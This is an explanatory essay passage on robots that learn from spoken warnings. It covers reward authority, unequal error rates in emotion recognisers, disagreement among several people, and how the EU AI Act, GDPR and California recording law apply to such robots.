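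Someone also has to decide who may change the robot's reward. Akalin and Loutfi mention a robot whose learning depended on who was present. It did not update its "social" drive around a user who sometimes hit it. It would be sensible for a household robot to let anyone stop it but only residents make lasting changes to its reward. If a guest warned it about the stairs, the robot could avoid them for the day and make the change lasting only if a resident confirmed the warning. The robot would need to recognise voices, which adds another source of errors, and a recording of the owner might fool it.

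This rule works for a staircase, where the guest and the owner want the same thing. It works less well if the guest objects to how close the robot drives to her. The owner may find the distance acceptable, but the guest is the one the robot might hit, so her objection should take effect without his approval for as long as she is in the house.

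## Unequal recognition errors, consent and the law

The guest's objection can change the robot's behaviour only if the recogniser detects it, and recognisers work better for some people than for others. A published accuracy figure doesn't show the difference, because it averages over all the speakers in the test. The figure also depends on what the developers counted as a correct answer.

### What counts as a correct label

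Observers choose the labels used to train and test most emotion recognisers. EmoRL's accuracy, for example, measures agreement with its annotators, who may be wrong about what a speaker feels. If listeners tend to hear a certain accent as angry, a recogniser trained on their labels will learn the same mistake. The test won't reveal the mistake, because similar listeners labelled the test recordings.

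Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019), in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, reviewed research on how well facial expressions match anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. The largest analysis they cite pooled 47 studies with 3,599 participants. On average, people made the expected face in 19% of emotional events, with a range of 15% to 25% across individual emotions. A robot that relied on the expected expressions would therefore miss about four events in five, even with a perfect camera.

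The reverse error, making the face without feeling the emotion, is harder to measure because most studies did not report it. Barrett and colleagues give the example of a smile that supposedly shows genuine happiness. In one study, only 8 of 55 winning judo fighters produced it, all while interacting with someone. Expressions also overlap. In the coding scheme Jirak and colleagues used, fear and surprise share six of their seven facial movements. Their software measured only one of the two movements that differ, a lowered brow.

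People posing an emotion on request match the textbook expression more closely than people who feel it, so a recogniser tested on posed faces will probably be less accurate in homes. Barrett and colleagues conclude that faces carry some information about emotion, but not reliably or specifically enough to diagnose what a person feels. Their review covers faces, so its figures do not apply to voices.

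The main reply, *Mapping the Passions*, appeared in the same journal. It defends the study of expressions by rejecting the six-emotion model that Barrett and colleagues tested. It argues that people distinguish dozens of emotions and express them through combinations of face, body and voice, so the failure of six textbook faces does not show how much expressions reveal in general. Finding that out would require large statistical models that also account for the situation. A later paper by Keltner, Brooks and Cowen describes emotions as blends of 20 or more kinds without sharp boundaries. Hume AI, which sells audio analysis and has a commercial interest in this view, lists the paper.

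The disagreement is about how much a better model could recover. Both positions leave a large role for context, and neither supports a fixed table that turns each frown into a penalty. In *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions*, actors posed for photographs in response to detailed scenarios. They portrayed only fear, happiness and surprise, out of 13 kinds of emotion, with moderate consistency, and viewers judged the faces differently when they also read the scenario. For a robot, the scenario includes where it is heading and how close the person is.

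A robot can also avoid part of the problem by detecting warnings instead of emotions, because speakers can say afterwards whether they were warning it. Developers could train and test a recogniser on those answers instead of on strangers' guesses about the speakers' moods.

### Whose warnings the robot misses

An emotion recogniser can score higher on men's voices in one test and on women's in another. *Is It Still Fair?* (2025) examines whether speech emotion recognisers that are fair on one collection of recordings stay fair on another. One system scored about 70 for men's anger and 60 for women's in one set of results, but 48 for men's and 64 for women's in another. A developer who responded to the first results by making the system more sensitive to women's voices might make the second results less fair.

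*CO-VADA* (2025) cites earlier work in which emotion recognisers scored higher for female speakers. It also lists wider problems in speech systems, including poorer recognition of some accents and dialects, more errors with children's and elderly people's voices, and significantly worse results for speakers with disorders such as dysarthria, which makes speech slurred or weak. These wider problems matter even for a robot that ignores emotion, because it still has to recognise the words.

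In *How to Explore Biases in Speech Emotion AI with Users?*, Borre, Wold and colleagues (2025) asked 12 teenagers and 12 adults over 55 to express emotions on purpose in Danish and English. They found no significant difference between the age groups or the languages. But with 12 people per group, a difference must be very large, about 1.2 standard deviations, for a simple comparison to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The speech emotion system also had some trouble with high-arousal emotions, which are the most likely to accompany a shouted warning.

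Culture also affects how people interpret faces. According to Barrett and colleagues, Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea interpret a wide-eyed, gasping face as a sign of anger or threat, whereas Western textbooks call it fear. *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* likewise reports little evidence of universal emotion perception in a Tanzanian community. A face recogniser trained on one population's labels may therefore mislabel another's expressions.

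When a robot learns from warnings, it gives less protection to people whose warnings it recognises less often. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a robot gains 4 points by cutting close behind a person in the kitchen instead of going round. Two residents each object half the time, and each recognised objection subtracts 10 points. The recogniser catches 90% of the first resident's objections and 60% of the second's, so the average penalties are 4.5 and 3 points. If the robot can tell the residents apart, it will learn to go round the first but keep cutting behind the second, even though both object equally often.

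If the robot ignored which resident was in the kitchen, and both were there equally often, the average penalty would be 3.75 and the robot would cut behind both of them. A penalty of 15 for the second resident's recognised warnings would raise her average to 4.5, but it would also increase the penalty from each false alarm in her voice by half, and someone would first have to discover that the recogniser misses 40% of her warnings. A stop button would help with that discovery, because each press without a recognised warning reveals a possible miss.

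Residents may respond to recognition errors by shouting. If the second resident discovers that the robot responds to 90% of her shouts, she has good reason to stop speaking calmly to it. If the developers then retrain the recogniser on recordings from her home, they will have fewer calm warnings to train it on. A person with a weak voice cannot shout, and may also be hurt most by a collision.

If a recogniser makes the opposite error and often mistakes a man's ordinary voice for anger, the robot will receive penalties whenever it is near him. A care robot might then learn to avoid a man who needs it to bring his medicine.

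### When several people disagree

Suppose two children cheer whenever the robot races down the hall, while their grandmother shouts at it to slow down. Each child's cheer adds 5 to the reward, and her shout subtracts 10. The total and the average are both zero, so the robot has no reason to slow down. Cheers from people who are not at risk should not cancel a warning from someone who is. Measuring danger separately from the reward and setting a limit on it, as in constrained reinforcement learning, prevents the cheers from cancelling the warning.

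At work, the people who disagree may also have unequal power. For example, a supervisor outside the reach of a robot arm may call "keep going" while a worker beside it calls "stop". The arm should obey the worker, and the supervisor's encouragement should not count as praise for the movement that alarmed her. In other cases, a worker may say nothing because her supervisor is watching, so her silence is even weaker evidence that the movement was safe.

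Two conflicting warnings can both be right. If one person shouts "not forward!" and another, standing behind the robot, shouts "not back!", each may have seen a different danger. A robot that stores a value for each action can lower the values of moving forward and moving back, and stay where it is. A program that adds both penalties to the robot's current location would instead teach it to avoid that location.

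For mild preferences, such as how close the robot may come, the program can learn a separate setting for each resident and use the more cautious one when both are present. If it combines their feedback, it should first average each person's remarks separately, so that someone who is home all day and comments ten times as often doesn't have ten times the influence.

### The European rules

The EU's AI Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. Biometric data here means data that a program derives from someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, including their voice, face, heartbeat and brain signals. The Act bans systems that infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. Elsewhere they are generally legal, but the Act classes them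 as high-risk.

The European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* explain how it interprets the ban. They are not binding, according to the Commission's announcement, *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025), and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The guidelines quote the Act's criticisms of the technology, including its "limited reliability, the lack of specificity and the limited generalisability". Barrett and colleagues made similar criticisms, and the Commission cites their review in a footnote.

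Under these guidelines, inferring from a raised voice that the speaker is angry counts as emotion recognition, but detecting the raised voice alone does not. EmoRL therefore meets the definition because it outputs the label "angry", whereas a robot that halts whenever it detects shouting should not. Describing what a system detects as an "angry attitude" does not exempt it.

A program that uses tone to decide whether a remark is a warning is harder to classify, because it does not identify an emotion but arguably infers an intention. The European Commission interprets the ban as covering intentions too. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* concludes that it does not, because the text of the ban mentions only emotions.

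The ban already applies, and so does a transparency duty that requires organisations using emotion recognition to inform the people exposed to it. The Digital Omnibus, a law amending the AI Act that took effect on 27 July 2026, delayed the duties for high-risk systems, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the digital omnibus* gives 2 December 2027 as the new start date for emotion recognition. The law firm VdA gives 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into products or used as a safety component.

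One of these duties requires providers of high-risk systems to look for and correct biases, including unequal errors, that could affect people's health or safety. To check whether a recogniser misses people with dysarthria, a developer needs to know who has it, which is sensitive health information. The AI Act already let high-risk providers process such data for this purpose under strict safeguards. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the legal text of the Omnibus, extends the permission to organisations that use high-risk systems and to providers and users of other AI, where strictly necessary.

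### Two factory arms and a care robot

A factory arm that receives a penalty whenever a nearby worker sounds angry is inferring emotion from a voice at work, so it is illegal unless the safety exception applies. The European Commission interprets safety as the protection of life and health, which rules out an arm that learns from workers' anger about damaged goods. Even if the aim is to prevent injuries, the employer must show an explicit need, limit how long and on whom it uses the system, and check whether something less intrusive would work. An emergency button or a program that recognises the word "stop" would be less intrusive and probably more accurate, so the exception will be hard to justify.

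In the Commission's closest example, an employer may measure workers' stress or concentration if a lapse would create a specific danger, as with dangerous machines, but may not use the data for anything else, such as judging performance. The guidelines do not address cases like the learning arm, where the danger comes from the machine rather than from the worker's own state, and the worker's anger is evidence of that danger.

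They also leave open whether training the arm is a separate purpose from stopping it. An employer could argue that both serve safety, but that argument is weaker if the training also makes the arm faster, or if managers can use the training logs to see who shouts most.

The arm is also subject to machinery law. As *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains, most of the AI Act's high-risk rules will no longer apply directly to machinery. Instead, the Commission must add equivalent requirements to the EU's machinery regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. They cover AI that serves as a safety component, which under EU law now depends on whether the provider intends the system to prevent or reduce risks. A manufacturer might therefore market learning from warnings as a convenience to avoid these requirements, but draft guidance described by Paul, Weiss would also take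 realistic failures into account, whatever the stated purpose.

If the same arm uses only the words and recognises "stop" as a command, it infers no emotion, so the ban should not apply. It is less clear whether the ban covers sentiment analysis of a transcript, like the filter in the Mario experiment. The European Commission says that inferring emotions from written text does not use biometric data, but its example is an article, and it gives none for transcribed speech. A transcript contains no pitch or loudness, which is a good argument for treating it as text, but that argument would no longer hold if a developer added tone of voice to improve accuracy.

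A home care robot that listens to its owner's voice is not in the owner's workplace, and the Commission lists care robots in the medical field as outside the ban. The robot's emotion recogniser would still be high-risk from December 2027. A care company that uses the robot must tell people about the emotion recognition, but a family that uses its own robot privately has no such duty because it does not count as a "deployer" under the Act.

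A visiting nurse, however, is at work in the same room. The Commission accepts that some systems will unavoidably pick up employees' emotions, and considers them outside the ban if assessing employees is not their main aim. The organisation using such a system must try to avoid screening employees and ensure the system does not harm them. But a robot that learns from warnings should listen to the nurse, who may be the first to notice that it is about to hit the patient. Her voice is then an intended input, and it is unclear from the guidelines whether the ban would apply. Using her words but ignoring her tone would be legally safer.

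### Consent to a robot that always listens

A robot must listen all the time to hear an unexpected "stop!", so it also hears visitors, children and private arguments. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to recordings of identifiable people. It exempts purely personal or household activities, but this does not cover a manufacturer that receives the recordings on its servers. The manufacturer needs a legal basis such as consent, must explain what it collects, and may collect only what it needs.

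The owner cannot consent on behalf of an adult guest. Consent is also doubtful at work, because the GDPR requires it to be freely given and an employee may be afraid to refuse. Yet the European Commission states in a footnote to its guidelines that emotion recognition under the safety exception will also need consent under data protection law. It does not explain how someone who has to work beside the arm could freely give that consent to an employer.

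A robot can be designed to keep less data. It can process sound on board, hold only the last few seconds, and delete the audio after labelling it. To learn from a warning, it needs the label, the time and a record of its own actions, but not the recording. Keeping every clip that an anger recogniser flags would be much worse for privacy. Most of those clips would be false alarms, and many of the genuine ones would be family quarrels.

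A person who withdraws consent may expect the robot to forget her. Deleting her recordings is easy, but the penalties have already changed the values the robot has learned, and it may be impossible to separate her influence from everyone else's.

Recognising individual voices adds another legal burden. The GDPR gives special protection to biometric data used to identify a person, whereas the AI Act's definition of biometric data does not require identification. A robot that labels a voice as angry without working out whose it is may therefore process biometric data as the AI Act defines it without triggering the GDPR's special rules. If it identifies speakers so that only residents can make lasting changes to its reward, the special rules apply as well.

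Outside the EU, section 632 of California's Penal Code could affect such robots. It prohibits intentionally recording a confidential conversation without the consent of everyone taking part. If a robot recorded its owner's private conversation with a guest, the owner's consent alone would not be enough. The section also covers eavesdropping with a recording or amplifying device, so deleting the audio quickly may not prevent a violation.
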